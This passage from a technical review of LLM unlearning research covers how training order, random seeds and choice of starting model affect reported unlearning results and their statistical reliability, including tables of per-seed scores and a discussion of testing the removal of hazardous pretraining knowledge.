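| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Models forgot material least when they had only just learned it. This held for gradient ascent in all five models, a result that would occur by chance about once in 1,024 such experiments if the material's position in training made no difference. It also held in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. Side effects also depended on the training order. In the two largest models, the change in mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

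The evidence about the first three positions is weaker, because most of these results come from one run per order, so some of the differences may be due to the seed. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds only for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then steadily widened, as the linear theory predicts for any small initial difference. They don't report fine-tuning and edit seeds separately, so the widening could come from either.

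Training order may also affect whether a model forgets an answer or only one wording of it. Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same answer, plus a refusal, in six different orders, then made it unlearn one wording. The other wording also became much less likely in two of the six models, the two that had learned the targeted wording first. If order had no effect, every pair of models would be equally likely to show this, and the chance of getting this pair would be one in 15. The result is suggestive but needs repeating with more seeds.

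Yu and colleagues don't claim that every kind of unlearning must fail. They exclude methods that also train on retained data, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, and methods with mathematical guarantees.

### Gains that hold over three seeds

Some improvements are large compared with the variation between repeats. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) adds a term to existing methods that pushes the model's activations on each example to be forgotten away from those on retained examples and towards those on a paraphrase of the same example. Tang and Khanna tested it with SimNPO on a three-billion-weight Llama model that had learned TOFU. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines forgetting with remaining ability.

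| Seed | SimNPO | SimNPO with the new term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.688 | 0.785 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 0.795 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.791 | 0.100 |

The average gain is 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Even with three repeats, the 95% interval for the average is narrow, at 0.093 to 0.107. Further training often restores knowledge that a model has unlearned, and here the new term reduced this recovery with every seed.

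Tang and Khanna call these training seeds, but every run started from the same released checkpoint, so in the terms used here they are edit seeds. The result is strong evidence about that checkpoint, but the gain on other checkpoints was quite different, at 0.050 for a model with one billion weights and 0.045 for one with eight billion. These models differ in size as well as seed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training seed, but it does show that the 0.003 greatly understates how much the gain can change with the starting model.

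Part of the gain may also come from a flaw in the score, which rises when a model doesn't reproduce the forgotten answer, even if it produces nonsense instead. At the standard strength of the new term, the measured coherence of answers to forgotten questions fell from 0.868 to 0.585. At a weaker setting, coherence was 0.887 and the score still rose by 0.078, so nonsense can't explain the whole improvement.

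*Unmerge* (2026), which introduces a method that adds and subtracts weight changes, comes closer to varying the starting model. One set of tests used three seeds, each setting new initial weights for both the model to be edited and the retrained model used for comparison, while the data order stayed fixed. When scores were averaged over the seeds, the methods ranked mostly in the same order as with a single seed.

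The paper also reports that the new method's variants had standard deviations 1.7 to 4.5 times smaller than those of two rival methods. But with three seeds each, two equally stable methods would have standard deviations that differ by a factor of 4.5 or more about 9% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores.

### Knowledge from pretraining

Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge that a model learned from web text during pretraining, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. A brief literature search found no study that repeated an unlearning experiment, on either hazardous or general knowledge, with models pretrained from several different seeds, though one may exist.

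Recent work typically uses one released model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, mainly used Llama-3.1-8B. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, ran their test of hazardous knowledge on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and Tang and Khanna ran theirs on Zephyr-7B. Success on all three models, which come from different developers, would be some evidence that a method generalizes, but each paper tests its own method. None of the papers can separate the effect of the pretraining seed from the effects of the model's design and data. One reason to expect a seed effect is that Chang and colleagues found that models from different pretraining runs disagreed more about which prompts to refuse than models post-trained from the same run did.

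These studies also lack the retrained models that the formal definition requires. Tang and Khanna use 25%, the accuracy of random guessing on four-option questions, in place of a retrained model's accuracy. They note that a model retrained without the hazardous text would probably score higher, because general knowledge helps with some questions. A method that pushes accuracy down to 25% may therefore remove more than the definition requires.

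A proper test would need two groups of pretraining runs, one on the full text and one on text without the hazardous material, with several seeds in each. Researchers would apply unlearning to every model in the first group and compare the results with the second. Small models would make this affordable, but they may know too little about the hazardous subject for the test to be informative. Researchers would also have to find every relevant document in the pretraining text, and Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) warn that listing every example of a behaviour may be impossible.
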